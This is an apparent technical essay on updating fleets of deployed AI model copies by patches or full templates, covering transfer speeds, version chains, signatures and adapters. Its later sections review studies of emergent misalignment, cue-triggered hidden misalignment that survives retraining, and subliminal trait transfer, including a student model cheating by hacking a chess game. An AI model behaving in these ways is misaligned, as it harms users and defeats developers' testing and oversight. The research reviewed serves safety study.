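| Prime Intellect | GLM-5.2 | 3.9 seconds | Pause, transfer and resumption |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2 | 7.2 seconds (53 by broadcast) | Transfer while the servers are paused |
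| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 7.5 seconds | Gathering, transfer and loading |
| *Checkpoint Engine* | Kimi K2 | 16.0 seconds | Update of 256 GPUs |

Licker and colleagues measured only about 42 milliseconds of data transfer that didn't overlap with other work, compared with 518 milliseconds for reassembling the weights and 357 for waiting for other machines. Sending fewer bytes to the servers would therefore have saved very little time.

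Prime Intellect found that pausing its servers also limited how quickly it could update them. The servers split the model between them, so they must all stop at the same point, or those still running will wait forever. At first they checked for a pause request only once every 32 rounds of calculation, and could spend 3 to 6 seconds waiting to stop. Checking every round cut the total update time from 9.3 to 3.9 seconds. Prime Intellect has not yet established whether the extra checks slow normal service.

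Direct transfers can also handle failures better, because a single failed machine can stop an entire broadcast. When Hao and colleagues shut down one of four copies during training, the other three continued, and the fourth received the current weights at the next update after it restarted.

### When a patch isn't worth the effort

A patch arrives sooner than a full model only if

(full size − patch size) ÷ link speed > extra time needed to make and decode the patch

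For the 8-billion-weight model in SparrowRL, the patch saves 15.4 GB of data transfer but takes about 5 seconds to extract. The two methods take the same time at about 25 Gbit/s, and above that speed the full model arrives first. For Baseten's much larger model, the patch saves about 768 GB but takes 22 to 27 seconds to decode and prepare, so the two methods take the same time at roughly 250 Gbit/s. These are rough estimates, since a good system overlaps the steps. A patch may still be useful above these speeds if most of the extra work happens before the pause.

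Tests by the engineer jonahsamost, described in *Faster RL Weight Transfers*, support this reasoning. The engineer estimated that sending a 756 GB version of GLM-5.2 between two eight-GPU machines would take at least 1.9 seconds at a combined 400 GB/s. The engineer then tried compressing the updates of smaller models. The files shrank by a factor of about 40 to 115, but the whole update became at most 1.6 times faster. One model with 30 billion weights in BF16 updated no faster. Keeping the old weights, compressing the differences and applying them took up nearly all the time saved on the network.

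Dropping compression and organising the full transfer better gave a larger improvement. In the original system, the receiving machines requested each group of weights when it was ready. In the new one, the trainer wrote the weights into the receivers' memory without waiting for a request, while the receivers were still processing the previous group. This reduced the update time from about 6.7 seconds to 2.0 for the model with 30 billion weights and to 2.4 for one with 32 billion.

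Patches can still be fast inside a data centre. Hu and colleagues report an update time of about one second for a model of around a terabyte. Peng and colleagues found patches up to 7.6 times faster than complete checkpoints within one cluster, though they compared them with a system designed to save and load checkpoints, not with the fastest direct transfers. Inside a data centre, software quality seems to matter more than the choice between a patch and a full model.

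For the 7-billion-weight model in the running example, neither compression nor a complicated transfer system is likely to be worthwhile inside a data centre. LMSYS measured a transfer time of 0.7 seconds for a model with 9 billion weights, both by ordinary broadcast and by direct transfer. There is even less to gain if the trainer and the copy share GPUs. According to slime's documentation, the two programs then only need to exchange a roughly 64-byte reference to the weights in memory, and the software will not make a patch.

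The link speed also determines how much to compress a patch. For shared storage slower than about 300 MB/s (2.4 Gbit/s), slime recommends shortening the positions of the changed weights and then compressing them. At 300 to 500 MB/s it recommends shortening them without compressing them, and above about 600 MB/s, sending them as they are.

### Mobile links and machines that are switched off

Robots and vehicles have much slower connections than any of these. Sending the complete 8-billion-weight model took more than nine minutes on the slowest link that Ruan and colleagues tested, which ran at 250 Mbit/s. On the 20 Mbit/s link from the running example, a 4.5 GB patch for a long training run takes 30 minutes to send, compared with 93 minutes for the template.

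Many machines are also online for only part of the day. Suppose a vehicle has a usable 20 Mbit/s connection for ten minutes a day. It can download 1.5 GB a day, so the template takes ten days and the 4.5 GB patch takes three. The vehicle has to save what it has received and continue from there the next day. If the developer releases a new template every week and the vehicle starts again with each one, it will never finish downloading one.

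Shared storage suits these machines better than direct sending because they can fetch the file whenever they come online. The developer has to keep the file available for as long as a machine might be offline. A machine that misses 30 daily patches of 108 MB has 3.2 GB to download, which takes 22 minutes at 20 Mbit/s. If every patch is available, this is still much faster than downloading the template.

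A local relay can make it practical to send the template to robots that return to the same building. If 50 robots share a 100 Mbit/s internet connection and each downloads its own copy, the downloads take more than 15 hours in total. A computer in the building could download the template once in 19 minutes, then send it to all 50 robots over a 1 Gbit/s local network in another 93 minutes. The robots could all receive it overnight while they charge, so their developer might not need patches for routine updates.

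A robot or vehicle can't safely change models in the middle of a task, so it may wait longer to make the swap than to download a small patch. It can download the patch during the task as long as the download doesn't compete with the running model for memory or processing time.

### Room for two versions

A copy can make the pause very short by loading the new model into memory while the old one is still running, then switching to the new one. For the 7-billion-weight model, this requires 28 GB for the weights alone, twice the usual amount. A robot with less memory can save the new model to disk, stop the old one and then load the new one. If the disk reads at 2 GB/s, loading its 14 GB takes 7 seconds, and no model controls the robot during that time.

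Servers face the same memory limit at a larger scale. A single layer of Kimi K2 can take up about 30 GB, so Hao and colleagues transfer the model one layer at a time to avoid running out of GPU memory. *Checkpoint Engine* switches to a slower method that doesn't overlap steps when memory is short. LMSYS's direct transfers need an extra 32 GB of main memory for each training GPU.

A sparse patch needs much less room if the copy can write the new values straight into the running model. The 108 MB patch takes up only about 200 MB after decompression. But some current systems lose this saving. Hugging Face's version keeps a complete second copy of the model in the server's main memory, because the serving software accepts only complete matrices. Baseten keeps one because it needs the old values to decode the next patch.

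If the power fails while a machine is overwriting its model in place, the stored weights may be a mixture of two versions. If the patch lists new values and is still on the disk, the machine can apply it again from the beginning. With a full model, the machine can keep the old file until the new one is complete, which requires another 14 GB of disk space.

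## Keeping every copy on the right version

A patch can arrive undamaged and still produce the wrong model, because it gives the right result only when applied to the version it was made for. Either the developer has to know which version each copy has, or the copy has to check its own version before applying the patch. Full redeployment avoids the problem by replacing whatever version the copy had before.

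### What happens on the wrong base

Suppose a model has only two weights, A and B, with four bits each, and goes through three versions.

| Weight | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 | 0111 | 0101 |
| B | 0100 | 0101 | 0101 |

The second patch, from version 2 to version 3, covers only A because B doesn't change. The developer can send either A's new value, 0101, or the XOR difference, 0010, which marks the bit to flip. Both forms work if the copy applies each of the two patches once and in order, but they fail in different ways if it doesn't.

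| What the copy does | Patches with new values | XOR patches |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the first patch and applies the second | A is correct, B keeps its old value | A becomes 0100, a value it has in no version, and B keeps its old value |
| Applies both patches, then the second one again | Both are correct | A goes back to version 2 |
| Applies the patches in reverse order | A ends up at version 2 | Both are correct |

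NVIDIA's tool for sending patches to model servers uses XOR by default, and its documentation, *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit*, warns that applying an XOR patch a second time undoes it. Merging an adapter into the weights twice also makes the weights wrong, because it adds the same change twice.

In the running example, a 108 MB patch changes about 34 million weights, so a copy that misses it could have that many wrong values. Later patches that contain new values correct some of them, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly, but a weight that never changes again stays wrong. One missed patch may hardly affect behaviour, since neighbouring versions are similar, but a copy that misses many can drift further from any version the developer has tested. If its owner reports a fault, the developer may be unable to reproduce it.

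Compressed weights cause a different problem. In the MXFP4 format, for example, 32 weights share a scale. If training changes the largest weight, the scale may change too, which can alter the stored values of the other 31. A list of new BF16 values doesn't include those changes. NVIDIA's tool therefore accepts only uncompressed BF16 or FP16 weights on the receiving servers. verl's developers plan to have their training framework compress the new version first and then compare it with the previous compressed version. This requires the model developer to reproduce each copy's compression exactly. A fleet with three number formats would need three patches for every update, and a customer who used an unknown compression program would still need a template.

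A customer may also have trained the model further. A patch with new values would then overwrite some of the customer's changes and leave others. The copy should reject such a patch even if its version number looks correct, because its weights have changed.

### Chains and anchors

Patches form a chain, with each one applied to the version that the previous one produced. A copy that joins late or falls out of sequence needs a complete model to start from, so developers periodically publish one, called an anchor.

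Let S be the size of a template and d the size of a patch. If every Nth update is an anchor and the rest are patches, the average amount of data per update is

(S + (N − 1)d) ÷ N

A new copy needs the latest anchor and every patch since then. It has the most to download just before the next anchor, when the total is

S + (N − 1)d

For the 14 GB template and 108 MB patches, this gives:

| Anchor every | Average per update | Saving compared with templates only | Most a new copy must download | Time at 20 Mbit/s |
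|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update (templates only) | 14 GB | None | 14 GB | 93 minutes |
| 10 updates | 1.5 GB | 89% | 15.0 GB | 100 minutes |
| 50 updates | 386 MB | 97% | 19.3 GB | 129 minutes |
| 200 updates | 177 MB | 98.7% | 35.5 GB | 237 minutes |

Going from 50 to 200 updates between anchors saves little more data on average but adds almost two hours to the longest catch-up. Anchors also limit how much data smaller patches can save. With an anchor every 10 updates, Hugging Face's default, the saving can't exceed 90%, even if the patches take up no space.

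Hugging Face points out that its storage service splits files into chunks and doesn't store or upload identical chunks twice, which could reduce the data stored and uploaded for each anchor. The savings are probably small, because if 1% of the weights changed at random positions, a chunk of 1,000 weights would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of staying the same.

By the same arithmetic, two anchors would account for Fireworks AI's 94% saving over 50 steps. Two anchors of 1,024 GiB and 48 patches of 20.3 GiB add up to 3,022 GiB, which is 94.1% less than the 51,200 GiB needed for 50 full models. One anchor would give a saving of 96%, and three would give 92%. This is a calculation from the published averages, since the company doesn't say how many anchors it sent.

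Copies that are up to date don't have to download anchors. Miahi and Belilovsky publish an anchor every 50 updates, but they also publish a patch for the same update. The trainer uploads one extra patch per cycle, and each up-to-date copy avoids downloading 13.9 GB. Across 10,000 copies, that saves 139 TB per cycle. How often anchors are published then affects only new copies, copies that have fallen behind, and the developer, who has to upload and store the anchors.

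### Copies that fall behind

In Miahi and Belilovsky's system, a copy exactly one version behind takes the *fast path* and applies a single patch. A copy further behind takes the *slow path*, downloading the latest anchor and applying every patch since. They give the following times for a 7-billion-weight model on a 400 Mbit/s connection.

| Step | Fast path | Slow path with nine patches | New copy, anchor only |
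|---|---|---|---|
| Download the anchor | None | 280 seconds | 280 seconds |
| Download patches | 2.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | None |
| Decompress and apply patches | 0.9 seconds | 8.1 seconds | None |
| Check the weights | 0.8 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Total | 3.9 seconds | 315 seconds | 281 seconds |

The slow path is simple and works even if the copy's weights are damaged, but it can be wasteful. An intact copy that has missed nine patches could apply them in about 35 seconds, according to the same figures. On a 20 Mbit/s link, downloading the nine patches takes about 6.5 minutes, while downloading the anchor as well takes 100 minutes. It would make sense to try the missing patches first and fetch the anchor only if the final check fails.

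This works only while the patches are still available. Miahi and Belilovsky keep the latest 100 patches, which cover about ten hours at six minutes each, and at least the latest ten anchors. Together these take up about 151 GB. A product with monthly updates could keep years of patches in the same space, though each patch would probably be larger.

A developer can also offer patches that skip versions. In Microsoft's description of updates for fleets of devices, an update to version 3 can include one patch from version 1, another from version 2, and the complete version 3 for every other device. Each device applies at most one patch, which can be much smaller than the chain it replaces. However, a developer who supports the last 12 versions has to make 12 patches for every release.

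The copies must also avoid reading files that are still uploading. Miahi and Belilovsky's trainer publishes separate small markers when a patch or an anchor is complete. Until the new anchor is ready, copies that need one use the previous anchor, so the longest catch-up can be slightly longer than the formula gives. If a patch fails to upload, the trainer uploads a complete model instead.

#### Waiting for every copy to confirm

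NVIDIA's tool handles failed deliveries differently. Its trainer keeps a *baseline*, a record of the weights that the servers should have, and makes each patch by comparing the new weights with it. If the trainer updated the baseline as soon as it sent a patch, and one server never received that patch, the next patch would leave out the missed changes because the baseline would already include them. The server would keep the old values until the same weights changed again.

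To prevent this, the baseline advances only after every server has confirmed that it has applied the whole patch. The servers stop producing answers until the update is complete. If a transfer fails partway, some servers may have a mix of old and new weights, and the tool doesn't undo the changes. It blocks further updates until someone reloads the affected servers from a known good version. The tool sends no anchors, so the operator has to get that version from elsewhere.

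This rule suits a group of servers in one training run, but not a large fleet of customers' machines. Even if each of 10,000 machines were online 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, all would be online at once only 37% of the time. Such a fleet needs patches between published, numbered versions, so each copy can catch up when it comes online.

### Checking the weights and the sender

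Miahi and Belilovsky compute their checksums with SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, so nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same checksum. verl and NVIDIA compute a checksum for each batch of data they send, which catches damage in transit. But an undamaged patch passes this check even if the copy receiving it has the wrong base version. To catch that error, the system has to check the copy's weights.

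NVIDIA's tool can compare a sample of the delivered changes with the trainer's values, but this check is off by default and would miss old errors in weights outside the patch. Miahi and Belilovsky's checksum catches these errors because it covers all the weights. After a mismatch, the copy starts again from an anchor.

It is safer to also check the base version before applying the patch. If a copy overwrites its running model and only then finds a mismatch, it has no usable model until it loads another. Hashing the whole model took 0.8 seconds on Miahi and Belilovsky's hardware, so a second check adds little time, although a robot's processor may be slower.

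A version number is a weaker check because it can still match after a customer has altered the weights. Hugging Face stores one in each patch file, but the simplified receiver code in its article doesn't compare it with the copy's current version.

The trainer and the copies also have to hash the same bytes in the same order. Miahi and Belilovsky hash the raw BF16 values in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware. A copy with compressed weights needs its own expected hash.

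A hash doesn't show who sent the patch. An attacker who can replace the patch in storage can usually replace the hash next to it. Developers prevent this with a digital signature, which they create with a private key. Each copy has the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Miahi and Belilovsky's trainer signs a list of the hashes of every file it publishes, so the copies can detect whether a storage provider has altered a file.

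### Old files with valid signatures

A signature on an old version still passes verification after the developer has replaced that version. An attacker could therefore send an old model with a known fault to one of the copies, or hide a newer model from it. In the running example, either attack would keep the outdated equipment instruction in use.

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, addresses this by dividing the signing between four roles, each with its own keys.

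| Role | What it signs | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that copies should trust | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each file | Altered files and endless downloads |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current Targets lists | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current Snapshot list | Presenting an old release as the latest |

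To look for an update, a copy first checks the Timestamp file's signature and expiry date, then follows the hashes and version numbers through the other lists to the file it needs. If an attacker keeps sending an old Timestamp file, it eventually expires, so the copy can detect that something is wrong even though the attacker can still block the update. The Update Framework's *Security* states the general principle that trust should expire unless someone renews it.

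The Timestamp key has to be on a computer connected to the internet because an automatic process regularly signs a new file with it. Someone who steals it can do little harm without the other keys. The Root keys should stay offline, and the developer can require several signatures, for example from three of five key holders. To return the fleet to an earlier model, the developer has to work within the protection against old versions, for example by publishing the old weights under a higher version number.

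#### Vehicles and other machines that are often offline

Uptane is a standard for vehicle updates that uses the same four roles but splits them between two servers. The *Image repository* holds the approved software, and people control it and update it fairly rarely. The *Director repository* runs automatically and decides which software each vehicle should install. In the basic arrangement, both repositories must sign for the same file, so an attacker who takes over only the Director can choose among approved files but can't add a new one. A counter that rises with each release can stop the attacker from choosing an older version, and a list of compatible hardware can rule out files meant for other machines.

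Uptane also helps when the developer does not know which base version a machine has. Each vehicle sends a signed report of its installed software, including file hashes and a number that prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The Director can use this report to choose a patch.

Uptane's deployment guide describes two ways to make the patches. The Director can compute each one on demand, which gives precise control over versions but may repeat the same work for many vehicles. Or it can prepare patches in advance for the most likely base versions. Prepared patches can also go into the Image repository, which offers more protection if an attacker takes over the Director. A developer who makes patches on demand could regain some of this protection by having each model copy check its rebuilt weights against a hash from the Image repository.

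A vehicle or robot may also run several models on separate computers. If the new movement model works only with the new vision model, the machine should switch both or neither. Uptane doesn't guarantee this, but its guide suggests some solutions. The simplest are to report the failure to the manufacturer or to try again. If every computer has room to keep its old software, one of them can coordinate the update and return them all to the old version if any fails.

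### Signatures for AI models

General update systems treat a model like any other file. In The Update Framework, for example, the files delivered are "opaque to the framework". Developers have recently created standards specifically for models. Google (2025) argues that these are necessary because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether an attacker has altered them. It describes signing as a first step towards trust in a model.

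The best-known standard is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It covers models of any size and format and supports several kinds of keys and certificates. NVIDIA uses it for all the models it hosts in its catalogue. Each signature covers a list of hashes of all the model's files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A hash of the weights alone would not show that a copy had the wrong tokenizer.

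A copy that updates by patch could check its files against the same signed list, as long as it can rebuild the new template's files exactly. A copy that stores its weights in a different arrangement can't do this directly.

The standard was still in development when OpenSSF (2025) announced it, and the group planned to add information such as the model version, training data and hardware. A more ambitious Internet-Draft by Sharif would also add signatures for compressed weights, particular running copies and each answer those copies produce. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

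None of these methods tests how a model behaves, so the flattering version of GPT-4o could have passed them all. The Uptane standard explicitly leaves harmful software inside a trusted package out of its scope.

### What only a template can do

The result of a patch depends on what the copy already has. Full redeployment puts the copy in a known state, so the developer doesn't need to find out whether it missed a patch, applied one twice, was damaged on disk or was changed by a customer. This is why Miahi and Belilovsky's copies return to an anchor (a full checkpoint) after a mismatch, and why Microsoft includes the complete version for devices that have no suitable patch.

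The copy still has to verify the template's hashes and signature. The developer also has to replace everything that affects the model's behaviour, because nobody may have tested the new weights with an old adapter or tokenizer. Full redeployment also erases any changes a customer made deliberately, so the customer may want to save them first.

Some updates leave little or nothing for a sparse patch to build on:

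- **Architecture.** A sparse patch lists positions in matrices that the copy already has. If the developer adds layers or makes the matrices wider, the new weights have no positions in the old model. A more general patch could add new matrices, but training the enlarged model would probably change many of the old weights too, and the software that runs the model may also have to change.
- **Tokenizer.** Each token has a number that selects a row in a table of vectors. A new tokenizer may give the same number to a different word. A copy with new weights and the old tokenizer would then look up the wrong vectors and could produce nonsense, so it has to switch both at once.
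- **Number format.** Converting a model from BF16 to FP8 rewrites every stored value, so a patch would be about as large as the new 7 GB template. The copies could do the conversion themselves, but only if they all follow exactly the same procedure.

### Adapters that stop fitting

Replacing the template can create a new mismatch if copies also use adapters. An adapter adds a change that was trained for one particular base model. A new base with the same architecture has matrices of the same shape, so the old adapter may load without an error and still give the wrong result. Suppose a weight was 0.50 but needed to be 0.58, and an adapter added the missing 0.08. If the weight is already 0.58 in the new base, the adapter raises it to 0.66.

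Matching patches to model versions can create a lot of work for developers. Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters, of about 160 MB each, to teach its on-device language model skills for their apps. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each version of the training toolkit matches a particular version of the model and a range of operating systems, so a developer with users on different systems had to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version. Apple advised developers to keep the adapters on a server so that each device would download only the compatible one.

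The download takes only 64 seconds at 20 Mbit/s. Training and testing take much more effort. Adapters need retraining when the operating system changes, and Apple told developers to evaluate every adapter on every model version, so five adapters and three model versions require 15 training runs and 15 evaluations. Apple recommended first trying better instructions or letting the model call outside tools, partly because of this retraining.

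Apple has since ended this option. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last, and it doesn't work with version 27 or later of the company's operating systems. A developer who asked for an update in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, suggested a newer framework, Core AI, for further customisation. Neither reply gave a reason for ending support.

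An app developer who used an adapter to correct the model's behaviour therefore needs another method for users who upgrade. However, a company that controls both the base model and the adapters can train the correction into the next template and remove the adapter in the same update, or have a new adapter ready before the template goes out.

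## Whether a small patch has small effects

A patch can reach every copy and fit the right base version, yet still change behaviour that the developer never meant to touch. Experiments since 2025 give little support to the assumption that a small file has small effects and needs less testing than a new template.

### Three ways to measure a change

A patch can be small because it takes up few bytes, because it moves the weights a short distance, or because it changes few of the model's answers. Patches are often small by one of these measures but not by another.

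A patch's size in bytes depends largely on how the developer encodes the change. Morris and colleagues' 26-byte patch, for example, can alter almost every weight in 196 matrices.

The distance in weight space is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 34 million weights each change by 0.0001, the distance is about 0.58. Changing a single weight by 0.58 moves the model equally far, but there is no reason to expect the two models to behave the same way.

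For outputs, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer. For one prompt it is

KL = sum over all answers of old probability × ln(old probability ÷ new probability)

and it is zero if the probabilities are identical. In the running example, suppose the old model gives the outdated equipment instruction 99.9% of the time and the correct one 0.1% of the time, and the patch reverses these figures. The KL divergence for that prompt is 6.89. If only one request in 10,000 concerns the equipment and nothing else changes, the average over all requests is about 0.00069. Now suppose another patch raises the probability of one turn of phrase from 50% to 60% in every answer. Its average is 0.020, about 30 times higher, although the equipment correction matters far more to anyone using the equipment. An average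 over outputs is therefore useful only if it covers the situations that the fleet meets, and it doesn't show which changes are dangerous.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The clearest evidence that a narrow change can have wide effects is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one kind of bad example also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the original training data as 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. Betley and colleagues then asked the trained models eight open questions unrelated to code, and another model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

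After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%, and an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights 4.7%. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

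The 20% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o misbehaved. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, which have 235 and 671 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that insecure-code training lowered alignment in four large models, including one with 397 billion weights.

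Turner and colleagues followed up in 2025 with a much smaller change, a single rank-1 adapter, which takes up about 16 KB for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*, training a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on reckless financial advice. Like Turner and colleagues, they found that misalignment rose sharply.

Rao and colleagues then tried to repair the model with good financial advice. At first, 40 examples seemed enough, and the repaired model even resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the bad advice could misalign the model again. A developer testing a corrective patch could make the same mistake if the patch changes the length of the answers as well as their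 content.

### When the smallest adapter did the most harm

In a July 2026 study, Drake and Eberstadt compared adapters of different ranks on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B. They trained each adapter on the insecure code from the original experiment and collected 800 answers to the eight questions. The file sizes below are calculated from the model's dimensions, assuming 16-bit numbers and an adapter on every large matrix.

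| What the training could change | Size of the file | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 17 MB | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 134 MB | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 537 MB | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.1 GB | 1.3% |
| All weights | Up to 65 GB | 0.3% |

The smallest patch was the most harmful. It also did little to train the model to write insecure code, which appeared in only 1.4% of its answers, compared with 5.4% at rank 64.

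Drake and Eberstadt attribute the result to the small adapter's limited capacity. It has too little to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a direction already present in the model's internal signals that goes with many kinds of misaligned answers, which also makes insecure code more likely. Training all the weights can build the narrow skill directly. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the rank-1 adapter moved the model's internal signals towards the misaligned direction and full training moved them away from it.

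The distance the weights moved doesn't seem to explain the difference. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the full training with a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values, but this did not produce the broad misbehaviour seen with low-rank adapters. Even with the strongest penalty, only 1.1% of answers were misaligned, although the model no longer learned to write insecure code.

The result holds only for one model size and one kind of training data. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Each rank in the table comes from a single training run. In four repeated runs at rank 32, misalignment averaged 3.4% rather than 5.1%, though full training stayed near zero each time. But when Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on a different kind of data, bad medical advice, about 22%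 of its answers were misaligned.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice. Average misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128, with one run for each combination. They used the same adapter settings at every rank, but small and large adapters often need different learning rates, so some of the trend may come from the settings.

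The content of the training examples seems to matter much more than rank. In another test, Nghiem and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same 1,000 questions about extreme sports, one with reckless answers and the other with careful ones. With the reckless adapters, 7% to 26% of the models' answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.5% with the careful ones. The adapters in each pair had the same number of weights, so nobody could have identified the dangerous one by its file size.

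Few developers would deliberately train on reckless advice, but wrong answers can get into a training set by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), cited by Drake and Eberstadt, reports an experiment on GPT-4o in which broad misalignment appeared only after about 25% of the health advice was wrong, compared with about 75% of the code. Stopping training earlier can also prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that in five of seven affected runs, stopping before misalignment appeared still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

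### Faults that appear only in some situations

Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual eight questions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. With an added instruction to format answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

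The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

Later training on good examples did not reliably remove these faults. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the code data. A developer who sends a second patch to repair the first could therefore see clean test results while the fault remains in the deployed copies.

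### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model that has picked up an unwanted trait can also pass it on to another model through training data that has nothing to do with the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it often named the owl as its favourite animal afterwards.

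Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the transfer worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model but failed between different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal signals in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals can reproduce those numbers most easily by shifting its own signals in the same direction, but that direction is less useful in a different model. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found some weak transfer between different bases.

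Identical copies automatically meet the condition that the teacher and student share a base model. If one copy writes examples that the developer uses to train a patch for the others, the patch can pass on that copy's traits. Filtering the examples by subject, or having people read them, may not prevent this. Copies don't pick up traits by reading each other's text in normal use, because their weights stay fixed. The risk comes from training on that text, as developers can do when they use imitation to spread a skill.

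Traits more serious than a favourite animal can also pass in this way. In the *Beyond Owls* experiments, a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. Another student, trained on number lists, tried to cheat by hacking a chess game in 58.3% of its attempts, up from 10.9% before training. Dubiński and colleagues strengthened some of these effects, including the cheating, by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens instead of only the tokens the teacher chose.

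Training a small patch can transfer a teacher model's preference to a student more strongly than training all the student's weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. Penalties that keep the weight change small also increased the transfer, and so did adding more lists.

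Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, earlier found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer instead declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Both groups found little or no transfer when they trained all the weights on datasets of this size, but Feng and colleagues produced it with far more data.

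The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time when given the opening instruction used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it. The untrained model chose the wolf 8.9% of the time. This fragility is of limited help to a developer whose product uses the same opening instruction in training and on every copy.

### Forgetting and regressions

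A patch can cause harm even when its training data is good, because training on a new task can weaken older abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. Users see it as regressions, where the new version fails questions that the old version answered correctly.

An overall score can hide errors that a patch introduces. A patch could raise accuracy from 90% to 92% on 10,000 questions while making 270 of the 9,000 formerly correct answers (3%) wrong.

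| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,730 | 270 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The gain of 200 correct answers is the net result of 470 repairs and 270 regressions. If each of the 10,000 copies handles 100 such questions a day, the fleet gives 27,000 wrong answers a day to questions it used to answer correctly. People who rely on those answers will see the update as a failure, especially if they ask the same kind of question every day. Some models choose their words partly at random, so a few answers would change even without an update, and running the old version twice shows how many.

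A fall in a model's score sets a minimum on the number of regressions. Aya-23's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0% with Arif and colleagues' safety patch, so at least 5.4 of every 100 questions, or about 11% of those it had answered correctly, went from right to wrong. The true number could be much higher, because newly correct answers would offset some of the losses.

Regressions also don't follow patch size in any simple way. In Nghiem and colleagues' rank comparison, Mistral 7B lost between 18 and 21 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at all three adapter ranks, even though the largest adapter was 32 times the size of the smallest. Qwen2.5-7B's score changed by less than 3 points across the same range of sizes with the same training data.

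### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The training method can greatly affect how much a patch changes a model's older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised training, then tested older abilities. Both methods produced similar improvements on the new tasks, but older scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning and fell much more with supervised training.

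A small experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues helps explain why. They trained a network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even one. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer, so the network could keep the ones it already tended to give. Supervised training pushed it towards an arbitrary selection of correct answers, which changed it more than the task required. The network lost more of its earlier ability to recognise pictures of clothing after supervised training than after reinforcement learning.

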